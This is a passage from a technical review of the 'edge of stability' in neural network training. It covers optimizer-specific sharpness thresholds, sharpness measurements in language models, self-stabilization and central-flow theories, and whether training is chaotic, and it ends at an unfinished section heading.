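The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness, and on a quadratic loss with P held fixed, its threshold is again 2/η. Cohen, with other co-authors, had earlier found that preconditioned sharpness settles near this threshold in full-batch training. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) starts from this finding.

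Adam also has momentum, but it averages past gradients instead of summing them. That shrinks its steps by a further factor of 1 − β and raises the threshold to match. The thresholds so far, with their values at η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, are:

| Method | What settles | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum, full batch | sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 380 |
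| Nesterov momentum, full batch | sharpness | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 136 |
| Random batches | batch sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum, small batches | batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 20 |
| Adam, full batch | preconditioned sharpness | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)) | 3,800 |

Weight decay hardly changes these numbers. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) proves that a decay of strength γ changes 2/η to 2/η − γ. With η = 0.01 and a typical γ of 0.1, the value drops from 200 to 199.9.

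Islamov and colleagues extend the idea to optimizers that are not rescaled gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step is the best step of a given Euclidean length, and other measures of length give other optimizers. If length is measured as the largest change in any single parameter, the best step changes every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient component. Islamov and colleagues define generalized sharpness as the greatest curvature over all steps of length 1 in the chosen measure.

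On the loss 5(x² + y²), the ordinary sharpness is 10. Under the sign-based measure of length, the step (1, 1) has length 1, so the generalized sharpness is 20. A run that starts with x = y multiplies its error by 1 − 20η at each step, so it becomes unstable at η = 0.1 instead of the 0.2 that the ordinary sharpness predicts.

In full-batch training of small image networks and a small Transformer, generalized sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η or somewhat above it. For the sign-based method on all of CIFAR-10, ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η, so measuring it alone would have missed the effect. The generalized sharpness values for this method are approximate because finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable, and a search with too few restarts underestimates it.

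Crossing the threshold also implies less here. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) points out that, on a quadratic, the result of Islamov and colleagues guarantees divergence only from starting points on a particular line, like x = y above, whereas ordinary gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point.

Do the thresholds hold accurately across optimizers? Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers, at five learning rates each, and divided the measured sharpness by the predicted threshold:

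| Optimizer | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|
| Polyak momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| Adam with weight decay | 0.97 |
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with η |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 at η = 0.01, 21.07 at η = 0.1 |

The first three are medians over all learning rates, and the method biases them towards 1. Lee and Lee counted only the stretch of training between the first time the ratio exceeded 0.75 and the last time it fell below, so a run far under the threshold would hardly be counted. The high values are harder to dismiss. Even in plain gradient descent, the sharpness can be well beyond "just above" 2/η, and for AdaGrad the threshold predicts the sharpness poorly.

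Lee and Lee propose replacing sharpness with the curvature along the step that the optimizer takes, and their version of the ratio stays near or below 1 for all 13. This is not much of an achievement, because the condition that their ratio is below 1, like Litman's condition on the average curvature along a step, holds exactly when the step lowers the loss. The ratio therefore has to hover around 1 in any run whose loss goes up and down. Islamov and colleagues say that a closely related quantity reaches 2/η "almost by definition". By contrast, finding the largest eigenvalue near the threshold is informative, because it could have stayed far away.

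### Language models

The largest model with a measurement of this kind seems to have 7 billion parameters. The evidence is less direct for larger models, because computing Hessian eigenvalues takes a lot of computation and some of the fast software for training Transformers doesn't support it.

Sharpness can still be measured directly in models with about 100 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models of this size with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models. At a constant learning rate, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted threshold and oscillated around it. Under a learning rate schedule, it fell while η increased at the start, stayed level while η was constant, and rose again as η decreased at the end.

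Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models with up to 787 million parameters, using more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. At each checkpoint, they tested for instability by replacing the loss of every batch with its quadratic approximation and simulating the optimizer on these approximations at a range of learning rates. If the simulated weights diverge at learning rates just above the one in use, but not below it, training is at the edge of stability. This test accounts for the randomness of batches, and it doesn't require choosing the right kind of sharpness first.

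The Hessian of a language model has negative eigenvalues. Directions of negative curvature are unstable at every learning rate, so the quadratic approximation always diverges eventually. After the initial warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one, so Cai and colleagues added just enough positive curvature to cancel it before running the simulation.

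At many checkpoints, the simulation began to diverge at a learning rate close to the one used in training. In one illustration, it stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times that rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Training left the edge of stability when the learning rate dropped, and after a large enough drop it did not return before the run ended. With small batches, after the early phase of training, the simulation stayed bounded at every learning rate tried.

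Very high learning rates, however, took training far past the edge of stability. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate averaged about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse than at lower rates.

The result for small batches seems to conflict with that of Andreyev and Beneventano, whose image networks reached the edge at every batch size. The studies differ in data, optimizer and definition of instability, so it's unclear which difference is responsible.

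Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that stretches all the directions it acts on equally. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon without momentum in models from 22 million to 1 billion parameters. When gradient descent runs on a parabola with curvature 2/η, each step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly undoes it, and oscillations neither grow nor shrink. With Muon, these no longer happen together. In models with 130 million parameters, generalized sharpness leveled off, but only after steps had reached the point of leaving the expected loss unchanged. At both 130 million and 1 billion parameters, successive steps were far from undoing each other. Curvature near the threshold is therefore no evidence that a language model trained with Muon is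 in a period-two orbit.

For models with 7 billion parameters, only a proxy for the sharpness is available. Kalra and colleagues search for the smallest learning rate η_c at which a step in the optimizer's update direction would raise the loss. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss, without computing the Hessian. They call 2/η_c the critical sharpness. For gradient descent on a quadratic, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along the corresponding eigenvectors, so it cannot exceed the true sharpness.

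They measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of pretraining and again during a second stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The learning rate was falling for most of this time, so the threshold was rising too, which is consistent with sharpness following the threshold.

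The measurement supports progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters, but it does not show whether the model had reached the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability threshold, and they had to rebuild the optimizer's running averages because they lacked the originals.

The same method provides one of the few links between curvature and what a model can do. Kalra and colleagues took training steps for OLMo-2 on a mixture of mathematics and the model's original data, and measured how long a step could be before the loss on another task rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, only very short steps avoided raising the loss on the original data. Steps could be longest without raising the loss on any of the tasks when about 70% of the mixture was original data.

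In actual training runs on 1 billion tokens, the best compromise between school mathematics problems and a general-knowledge test came at about 60%. High learning rates with little original data gave the best mathematics scores but hurt general knowledge. This limit on step length concerns a loss that the optimizer is not minimizing, so it would exist even if sharpness never reached 2/η during training.

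## Why sharpness stays near the threshold

On a parabola with sharpness above 2/η, an oscillation grows forever, but in a network it grows only until the sharpness drops back below 2/η. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) derived this drop from the cubic term of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out.

A simple example is the loss ½S(z)x², where z is the position along a valley floor and x is the distance from the floor. The curvature S(z) increases with z, so the valley walls get steeper as z increases. Anywhere on the walls, the loss also slopes along the valley, with gradient ½S′(z)x², so a gradient step moves z a little towards the flatter end. This slope is the same on both walls because it depends on x². When a run bounces from wall to wall, the steps across the valley cancel, but the small steps along it add up.

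The gradient ∇S of a network's sharpness S points in the direction in which S rises fastest. At a distance x along the sharpest direction, the gradient of the loss contains an extra term ½x²∇S. Gradient descent moves against this term, so every step of an oscillating run also pushes the sharpness down.

### One cycle in four stages

Damian and colleagues expand the loss around a point where the sharpness is exactly 2/η. They follow the displacement x along the sharpest direction and the excess y of the sharpness over 2/η. The motion depends on two constants:

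α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖²

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, so it is positive during progressive sharpening, and β measures how strongly oscillation lowers the sharpness.

While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, the multiplier along the sharpest direction is 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy), and the oscillation grows. The extra gradient term lowers the sharpness by ηβx²/2 per step, which outweighs the rise when |x| exceeds √(2α/β). The sharpness then falls until y is negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the sharpness can start rising again. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization. In equations:

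x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 20,000. The threshold is 200, the sharpness rises by 1 per step when there is no oscillation, and the balance amplitude √(2α/β) is 0.1. From x = 0.02 and y = 0, the first values of x are 0.0200, −0.0200, 0.0202 and −0.0206, while the sharpness goes from 200 to 202.9. Iterating further gives:

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
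| 0 | 0.020 | 200.0 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 209.5 |
| 20 | 0.104 | 216.3 |
| 28 | 0.257 | 197.3 |
| 35 | 0.077 | 176.9 |
| 40 | 0.022 | 180.5 |
| 60 | 0.003 | 200.4 |

The sharpness peaks at step 20, when |x| passes 0.1. |x| then peaks at step 28, when the sharpness falls back through 200. Each overshoots because it responds to the other with a delay.

In continuous time, these equations are a form of the predator–prey model from ecology, and the cycle repeats exactly. A smaller initial oscillation gives the sharpness more time to rise, but the effect is only logarithmic. If a₀ is the starting |x| divided by the balance amplitude, the largest excess sharpness is

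√(α(a₀² − ln a₀² − 1))

which is about 15 in the example. Starting with an oscillation a thousand times smaller raises it only to 40.

The bursts on the two-factor loss work similarly, except that nothing pushes the sharpness back up afterward. A single burst therefore ends the instability permanently, whereas a network that keeps sharpening returns to the threshold repeatedly.

### Minimizing the loss under a limit on sharpness

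The feedback restricts motion only along the sharpest direction and along ∇S. In all other directions, gradient descent goes on lowering the loss. Damian and colleagues conclude that at the edge of stability it approximately solves a constrained problem:

minimize L(θ) subject to S(θ) ≤ 2/η

The training run stays close to the path of projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point of the stable region. The loss along that path falls steadily, and the oscillation adds about x²/η to it, so the training loss goes up and down over a few steps but falls over many.

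Their theorem requires that only one eigenvalue of the Hessian reach the threshold and that α stay positive along the constrained path. It also requires bounds on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. It covers a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), the same scaling as the length of a cycle, so it does not guarantee that the run follows the constrained path throughout training.

The theory assumes that α is positive, so it explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η but not why descent raises the sharpness in the first place. The learning-rate sweeps in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* compare ten optimizers that differ in how they combine past gradients, all training the same small tanh network on CIFAR-10 from the same starting point. After η was rescaled by the total weight that each optimizer gives to a gradient over time, their sharpness curves almost coincided until each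 reached its own threshold. A convolutional network and a small Transformer each had a differently shaped curve. So the rise appears to come from the network, the data and the loss, and not from how the optimizer combines past gradients. It is not known which property of networks produces the rise, except in small models whose weights have to grow to fit the data.

Damian and colleagues tested their equations on a fully connected and a convolutional network, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer Transformer trained to classify sentence sentiment. The predictions closely matched the measured loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout training but moved steadily away from gradient flow. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled near √(2α/β) and the sharpness near 2/η.

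These tests are demanding because the theory must correctly predict both the timing and the size of each burst. But the equations use values of α, β and the other derivatives measured on the network along the constrained path, so they cannot predict a run from its architecture and data alone. With logistic loss, the bound on the fourth derivative sometimes failed, and Damian and colleagues needed a more general version of the equations.

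### Predicting the average path

The details of a cycle depend on how small the oscillation was when the cycle began, but the average of x² does not. Over a full cycle, y returns to its starting value, so the increases ηα and the decreases ηβx²/2 must cancel. The average of x² is therefore 2α/β. In the table above, x² varies by a factor of about 10,000, yet its average over the 60 steps is 0.0099, close to the 2α/β value of 0.01.

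In their later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues build a theory on such averages. They write each iterate as a slowly moving centre w plus an oscillation along the sharpest direction. In the time-averaged gradient, the part linear in the oscillation cancels, and the cubic term contributes half its variance σ² times ∇S. The centre then follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where one unit of time is one step. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² must be exactly large enough to stop the sharpness from rising, which gives σ² = 2α/β again. Substituting this value removes from the gradient its component along ∇S, so the centre slides along the boundary of the stable region. Cohen and colleagues call this path the central flow.

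When several eigenvalues are at the threshold 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three conditions determine Σ: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the oscillation must lie in the directions whose eigenvalues have reached 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. The solution also allows an eigenvalue to drop below the threshold when the gradient would lower that eigenvalue.

In one test, a vision Transformer was trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The largest Hessian eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and the second largest reached it at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved further and further from gradient flow. Later, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, Σ closely matched the measured variance of the oscillation in each of the three directions, although the oscillations looked erratic. The central flow also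 predicted the smoothed training loss, as the loss at the centre plus 1/η times the sum of these variances. Similar tests succeeded on several other architectures.

In the central flow, increasing the learning rate η makes the run move faster along its path and separately shrinks the region in which the path must stay. The learning rate can therefore change the flow's solution only once the run has reached its threshold.

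The same balance argument leads to the formula of Liao and colleagues for how far random batches hold the sharpness below 2/η. The batches add a kick of variance η²s² to x at each step, where s² is the gradient variance along the sharpest direction. For x² to average 2α/β despite these kicks, the oscillation must be slightly damped. At a sharpness of 2/η − |y|, damping removes about 2η|y|x² of variance per step, and setting this equal to η²s² gives

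|y| = ηβs²/(4α)

which is their formula with β as the strength of the feedback.

The central flow becomes less accurate as η grows. On some problems, terms beyond the cubic make it mispredict Σ, and the error accumulates over a long run. Large spikes can also make it deviate from the actual trajectory. The last two problems are more common with cross-entropy loss than with squared error. Cohen and colleagues derived the flow by informal averaging, so it is unclear in advance when it will hold.

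*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies a limit in which it should hold exactly. The loss is g + εh, where g forms a steep valley, h slopes gently along it, and ε is small. The oscillation changes sign at every step, a self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. As ε goes to zero, more cycles fit into any given stretch of the drift, which justifies averaging over them. The derivation is not a rigorous proof, and it assumes that the run stays in the stable part of the valley.

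This assumption can fail if nothing pushes the iterate off the valley floor. The oscillation then shrinks to almost nothing while the sharpness is below the threshold, and the sharpness climbs far past 2/η before the oscillation becomes large enough to stop it. In Berthier's simulated example, the oscillation grew so large when it returned that the run diverged. In practice, a slope across the valley, gradient noise or rounding error will usually keep the oscillation from becoming that small.

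### One sharp direction and several

In the table, the run begins its first cycle with an oscillation of 0.020 and ends it with one of 0.003, so its next burst will be larger. The continuous equations, unlike the discrete ones, produce cycles that repeat exactly. In networks with one unstable direction, the bursts shrink and the oscillation settles.

Berthier calculates how the bursts grow or shrink when the loss has a cubic term across the valley, ½ζx³, which makes one wall steeper than the other. The bursts grow if ζ² is below 2/9 and shrink if it is above. The two equations of Damian and colleagues correspond to ζ = 0, so their bursts grow. A sufficiently lopsided valley therefore damps the cycles, but which property of a network's loss damps them is an open problem.

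Once a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the fluctuations become larger and no longer die out. Berthier explains this by counting. To hold two eigenvalues at 2/η, the oscillation has to cancel three upward pushes, one on the curvature of each direction and one on the coupling between them. A steady oscillation has only two adjustable numbers, its sizes along the two directions, so it generally cannot cancel all three. The oscillation must keep changing so that the pushes cancel on average. In a small network that Berthier trained at η = 0.03, the fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold and grew when a second reached it.

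The original self-stabilization theorem does not cover the case of several unstable directions, which Cohen and colleagues describe as more common. The central flow covers this case, but it predicts only the average path and the variance of the oscillation.

### Overshoot and spikes

In the central flow, the oscillation adjusts instantly, so sharpness stops rising at exactly 2/η. In real runs, sharpness overshoots this value and then swings above and below it, as in the table. Two models from 2026 give the size of the oscillation its own equation of motion.

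Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat each pair of consecutive iterates as the two ends of a rod. The midpoint of the rod moves by exactly −η times the average of the gradients at its ends. Half the difference between the ends changes sign at every step, which no smooth equation for it could follow, so they track its outer product with itself, which does not depend on the sign. Because the model evaluates gradients where the iterates are, it does not need a cubic approximation. On the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, for example, it gives the correct period-two orbit, with

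w² = (S − 2/η)/Q

when S is slightly above 2/η.

In neural networks, Rod Flow tracked gradient descent about as well as the central flow did. It did better on a convolutional network and somewhat worse on a fully connected network and a Transformer. Regis and Chewi started all the flows only after the turbulent onset of the edge of stability, so these comparisons provide little evidence about large spikes. They also note that the gradient sometimes jumps by orders of magnitude, which no differential equation can reproduce.

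Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three equations. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, the direction of the oscillation turns towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and its size x obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

where one step of gradient descent takes a time η. The size now lags behind the sharpness, so the model reproduces the overshoot and ringing at the onset. Marion tested it on four architectures, each trained on a small subset of CIFAR-10. Its bursts drifted somewhat out of time with the real ones when he integrated the equations finely.

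Edge Flow also suggests an explanation for loss spikes. When x suddenly becomes large, the centre has to turn sharply, and a full-sized step overshoots the turn. In a small fully connected network, dividing each step of the centre into eight smaller ones suppressed the spike without removing the feedback. Raising the minimum size of x also reduced the spike and the overshoot, as the formula for the largest excess sharpness suggests. Marion proposes adding a little noise along the sharpest direction to prevent spikes in large-scale training, but did not test this.

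### The threshold from pairs of iterates

Self-stabilization describes what happens once a run is near the threshold. Litman instead derives the number 2/η from a function of two points:

L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives y = x − η∇L(x), which is one step of gradient descent. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero as well means the next step leads back to x. Both derivatives are therefore zero exactly at the fixed points and period-two orbits of gradient descent.

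Let d be a step and r the weighted average curvature along it, the one that determines whether the loss falls. Each step changes the loss by −½‖d‖²(2/η − r). Summing over a run, Litman obtains

average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of ‖d‖²)

where the average gives each step the weight ‖d‖². The loss can fall only by a finite amount. If the steps never die out, so that the sum of their squared lengths grows without limit, the average curvature has to approach 2/η.

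Litman presents this as the reason that training is forced to the edge from any starting point, but the argument depends mainly on the condition that the steps stay large. On a parabola with curvature 20 and η = 0.05, a run that starts at distance 1 reaches the minimum in one step. The loss falls by 10 and the sum is 1, so the formula gives 40 − 20 = 20, which is the curvature of the parabola and only half the threshold. The identity holds for every run, including those that converge without instability. It implies that a run whose steps stay large must have curvature near 2/η along them, but it doesn't explain why the steps stay large.

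Litman also uses this function to derive a coefficient from the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. Its sign determines whether the period-two orbit appears above or below the critical learning rate. In one variable, the sign test reduces to the condition 3(L‴)² > L″L⁗ that Chen and Bruna found. For sufficiently wide two-layer linear networks, the orbit of the strongest direction appears above the critical learning rate and grows continuously from zero.

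### Why the doubling usually stops at two

On the double well, the oscillation cannot change the curvature at the minimum, so each increase in η moves the run further through the period-doubling cascade. In a network, once a run crosses the first bifurcation, the oscillation lowers the sharpness and brings the run back towards that bifurcation before it can reach a second.

Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network with one training example. They describe a run by the error p of the output and by a number q, which is 2/η divided by the squared length of the output's gradient. When the error is zero, that squared length is the sharpness, so q below 1 means that the minimum is too sharp. To a first approximation, one step takes

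p → p(1 − 2r(p)/q), with r(p) = ℓ′(p)/p

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the error. Song and Yun use losses such as ln cosh(p), which is close to ½p² near zero and nearly straight further out, so that r falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows.

Each step with a nonzero error raises q by a small amount proportional to η². With q fixed at 0.9, the error would settle into a two-cycle between about 0.584 and −0.584, where r(p) = 0.9, and with q fixed anywhere above 1 it would die out. As q rises, the error first approaches the two-cycle for the current q, in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/η). It then follows the narrowing cycle for a number of steps that grows like 1/η², until q reaches 1 and the oscillation dies out. With the ln cosh loss, the final sharpness is about 2/η − 1.5η, or 199.985 for η = 0.01.

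So the fast motion follows the bifurcation diagram of a one-variable map whose parameter drifts slowly back to the first threshold. In a two-parameter model with a nonlinear unit, Song and Yun observed a run that passed from a four-cycle to a two-cycle before it converged. Kreisler and colleagues saw the same backward movement in chains of weights.

The sharpness also rises in these models, but for a different reason than in the networks of the previous section. The ln cosh loss is flatter far from the minimum, so the sharpness at the current point is below 2/η while the oscillation is wide and rises as the oscillation narrows. The minimum itself becomes flatter over the same period. Progressive sharpening, by contrast, happens before any oscillation begins.

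The evidence for a slow drift along a known bifurcation diagram comes from networks trained on a single example. In that setting, tanh networks 256 units wide followed the predicted curve from different starting weights, but networks 64 units wide did not. With 50 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, runs from different starting points still followed a common curve, but not the one the theory predicts.

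A rough calculation suggests why networks rarely get past the two-cycle. On the double well, the two-cycle loses stability when the sharpness at the minimum is about 24% above 2/η. In the numerical example at the start of this section, the excess peaked at 8%, and only for a few steps. The excess at which a network's two-cycle loses stability depends on the shape of its loss, and with ln cosh the first approximation has no second doubling. But the relative excess reached during training grows with η√α, so large steps or rapid sharpening could push a run past the two-cycle.

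The feedback also requires flatter regions that still fit the data. The two-factor loss has no such regions left once η is above 1 and the weights are balanced. Increasing η further then produces the full period-doubling cascade of the double well.

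## Whether the training of real networks is chaotic

The feedback that lowers the sharpness keeps most networks near their first bifurcation, so they rarely reach chaos through the period-doubling cascade. Chaos could still arise because a network can have several unstable directions at once, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Damian and colleagues write that gradient descent at the edge of stability is "far from being chaotic", and averaged theories such as the central flow and Berthier's expansion in separate timescales track training runs through many oscillations. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) treats the same regime as chaotic.

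Part of the disagreement is about what counts as chaos. Damian and colleagues claim that a cubic expansion predicts the loss and the sharpness when one eigenvalue is at the threshold, but they did not measure whether nearby runs separate. Nearby runs can separate exponentially for a while without chaos. On the double well, two runs of gradient flow that start 10⁻⁸ to either side of the maximum at 0 separate exponentially for about 18 units of time and then settle at opposite minima. Gradient flow is never chaotic, so a positive Lyapunov exponent over a limited time can result from starting near a maximum or a saddle.

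### Nearby runs in small networks

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, directly measured the separation between nearby training runs. Their network has 83 parameters and classifies iris flowers into three species from four measurements. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent, then trained copies whose starting weights each differed from the original's by at most 10⁻⁸. At every step, they added up the absolute differences between each copy's weights and the original's.

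With η = 0.01, the copies drifted apart slowly and irregularly, while their loss curves coincided. With η = 1, the distance typically grew exponentially at first. The average exponent was about 0.33 per step over 500 starting points, which means the distance grew by 39% a step. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁸ would reach order 1 in about 56 steps. The average excludes roughly a tenth of the starting points, where an exponential fitted badly or the exponent was below 0.05.

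The separation in the iris network is probably not the harmless kind that gradient flow also produces. At η = 0.01, 4,000 steps cover the same flow time as 40 steps at η = 1, and over 40 steps an exponent of 0.33 multiplies a distance by about 500,000. Danovski and colleagues saw no such growth at η = 0.01, so the large steps seem to matter. The evidence is weaker for a network of about 50,000 weights that they trained on handwritten digits, because the early exponential growth also appeared at η = 1, where the loss fell smoothly.

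Late in the iris runs at η = 1, the distance between copies often oscillated with a short period, as if the runs had settled into cycles. Lasting irregular motion appeared only at η = 5, where the loss switched between a nearly period-three pattern and irregular bursts. This is the best candidate for lasting chaos in this network, but at that learning rate the network classified flowers about as well as random guessing.

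Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, followed up by training a network of 50,890 parameters on 60,000 images of digits. At η = 10, the exponent averaged 0.68 over 50 starting points, so distances nearly doubled at each step for about 30 steps. There was no clear exponential growth at small learning rates, but by η ≈ 7.5 it occurred from virtually every starting point. After training stabilised, the sharpness was close to 2/η. They conclude that a chaotic transient in the first few dozen steps precedes the edge of stability.

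Exponential growth can end while training is still chaotic, because two runs on a bounded attractor can only get so far apart. Testing whether later training is still sensitive requires making a new copy at that later point. Danovski and colleagues did this only at η = 0.01, after 4,000 steps, and the distances then mostly stayed level or shrank slowly.

Jiménez-González and colleagues also found that the network reached 90% test accuracy fastest near η = 7.5, and suggest that chaos helps the search. But larger steps speed up training until instability interferes, so the fastest learning rate should lie near the onset of instability even if chaos contributed nothing. Their starting weights were also about 20 times larger than is usual for a network with 784 inputs, which may affect the strength of the early transient.

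### Separation at the threshold

Farid measured separation late in the full-batch training of a single-block transformer that learned to predict random symbol sequences. At small learning rates, the loss fluctuations changed sign at nearly every step, with a correlation of about −0.99 between consecutive steps. For η of 1 or more, the alternation was much less regular, with a median correlation between −0.66 and −0.32, depending on the starting point and data.

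In 26 runs across this range, the sharpness was 5% to 14% above 2/η, and between two and six eigenvalues exceeded the threshold. If the sharpest direction stayed fixed, a sharpness 5% above the threshold would stretch a deviation by a factor of 1.1 per step, or 1.21 over two steps. The largest average stretching factor over two steps was between 0.9998 and 1.019. At 1.019, a difference of 10⁻⁸ would take about 2,000 steps to reach order 1, compared with fewer than 30 in the early training of the digit network. Farid calls the dynamics "neutral or weakly chaotic".

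The sharpest directions at consecutive steps were almost perpendicular, with a median angle of 86 degrees. A deviation that one step stretches therefore lies mostly outside the direction the next step stretches most. The double well's two-cycle at η = 1.1 is also stable, even though one of its two steps doubles deviations. Neither sharpness above 2/η nor an irregular loss curve is enough to establish chaos.

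The update rule matters too. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, studied optimizers that shorten steps when the gradient or momentum is large. In the simplest case, the loss is a parabola and there is no momentum, and the gradient y changes at each step by

y → y − a·y/(1 + y²)

where a is the learning rate times the curvature. Above a = 2, where ordinary gradient descent diverges, the run settles into a two-cycle between √(a/2 − 1) and −√(a/2 − 1), so at a = 3 it alternates between 0.71 and −0.71. At a = 4 this symmetric cycle gives way to a pair of lopsided two-cycles, which double their period at a = 5, and chaos begins near 5.32.

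Other rules for shortening the step keep the symmetric two-cycle stable at every learning rate. With strong momentum, a run can still end in a four-cycle or in chaos, because a stable orbit need not attract every starting point. In full-batch training of a network, rules of this kind kept training near the threshold calculated for the shortened step. Whether the oscillation is regular therefore depends on more than how far the learning rate is above the threshold.

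Itin also shows that instability can set in late when the sharpness rises slowly. With momentum β = 0.9, deviations along the sharpest direction shrink by about 5% per step over most of the range below the threshold, and growth above the threshold must first reverse this shrinkage. If the sharpness starts at half the threshold, a deviation regains its original size only when the sharpness is 8% above the threshold. If it starts at a tenth of the threshold, the figure is 11.8%. Noise shortens the delay, but in noise-free training, a measurement that stops soon after the sharpness crosses the threshold can miss the instability.

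### The sharpness dimension

Tuci and colleagues infer chaos from the Hessian instead of comparing runs. Training with random batches applies a different map at every step, so they need a definition of an attractor that allows for this. Imagine that runs start from every point of a bounded region in the distant past and all receive the same endless sequence of batches. As the starting time moves further back, the runs' present positions approach the pullback attractor, if one exists. The attractor is a single point if all the runs come together, and it can be a fractal if the maps keep stretching and folding the region.

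Near a given set of weights, one training step multiplies a small deviation by the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the batch loss. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of this matrix are its stretching factors in perpendicular directions. For each k, let λₖ be the largest value of ln σₖ anywhere on the attractor, averaged over batches. If j is the largest number for which λ₁ + … + λⱼ is not negative, the sharpness dimension is

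j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

For example, if the exponents are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, the running sums are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, so j is 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. Roughly, this means that volumes on the attractor shrink but areas need not. The dimension is 0 if λ₁ is negative, and it equals the number of parameters if no running sum is negative.

Tuci and colleagues prove that the dimension limits the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and on the training data, at the worst point of the attractor. For n training examples and a loss between 0 and B, the main term of the bound is

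2B·√(4·dimension·ln(1/δ)/n)

where δ is a small distance that measures how finely the proof covers the attractor. The other terms depend on how fast the loss can change with the weights and on how much the attractor reveals about the training data. The gap can never exceed B anyway. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the main term is below B only if the dimension is below about 800. The theorem also assumes that a bounded attractor exists, which is doubtful for cross-entropy without weight decay, because the weights can keep growing once the network classifies every training example correctly.

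The sharpness dimension can be large without chaos. On the double well's stable two-cycle at η = 1.1, the slope at the sharper point is −2.01, so λ₁ is ln 2.01, which is positive. The sharpness dimension is therefore 1, the maximum for one variable, although the attractor is just two points and nearby runs converge to it. This happens because λ₁ measures the largest stretching anywhere on the attractor, whereas the Lyapunov exponent averages stretching over the run.

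Still, the sharpness dimension predicts the generalization gap fairly well in experiments. Tuci and colleagues trained a network of 12,960 parameters on handwritten digits, using 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The dimension had a higher rank correlation with the gap than the other measures they tried, some of which require the whole path of training. In a network of 278,800 parameters, an estimate of the dimension again had the highest correlation over the full grid of learning rates and batch sizes. When only the learning rate or only the batch size varied, it did about as well as the other measures.

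They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on WikiText-2. The estimated dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gap across three optimizers, while ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation under AdamW. In runs where test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training data ("grokking"), the dimension and the gap changed together.

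These correlations are some evidence that the full spectrum of the Hessian is related to generalization, but little evidence of chaos. Tuci and colleagues calculated the dimension from Hessians at individual sets of weights, where a direction of negative curvature counts as stretching at any learning rate. λ₁ alone, the quantity closest to a Lyapunov exponent, had a weak negative correlation with the generalization gap in the smallest network.

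### Copies of a larger network

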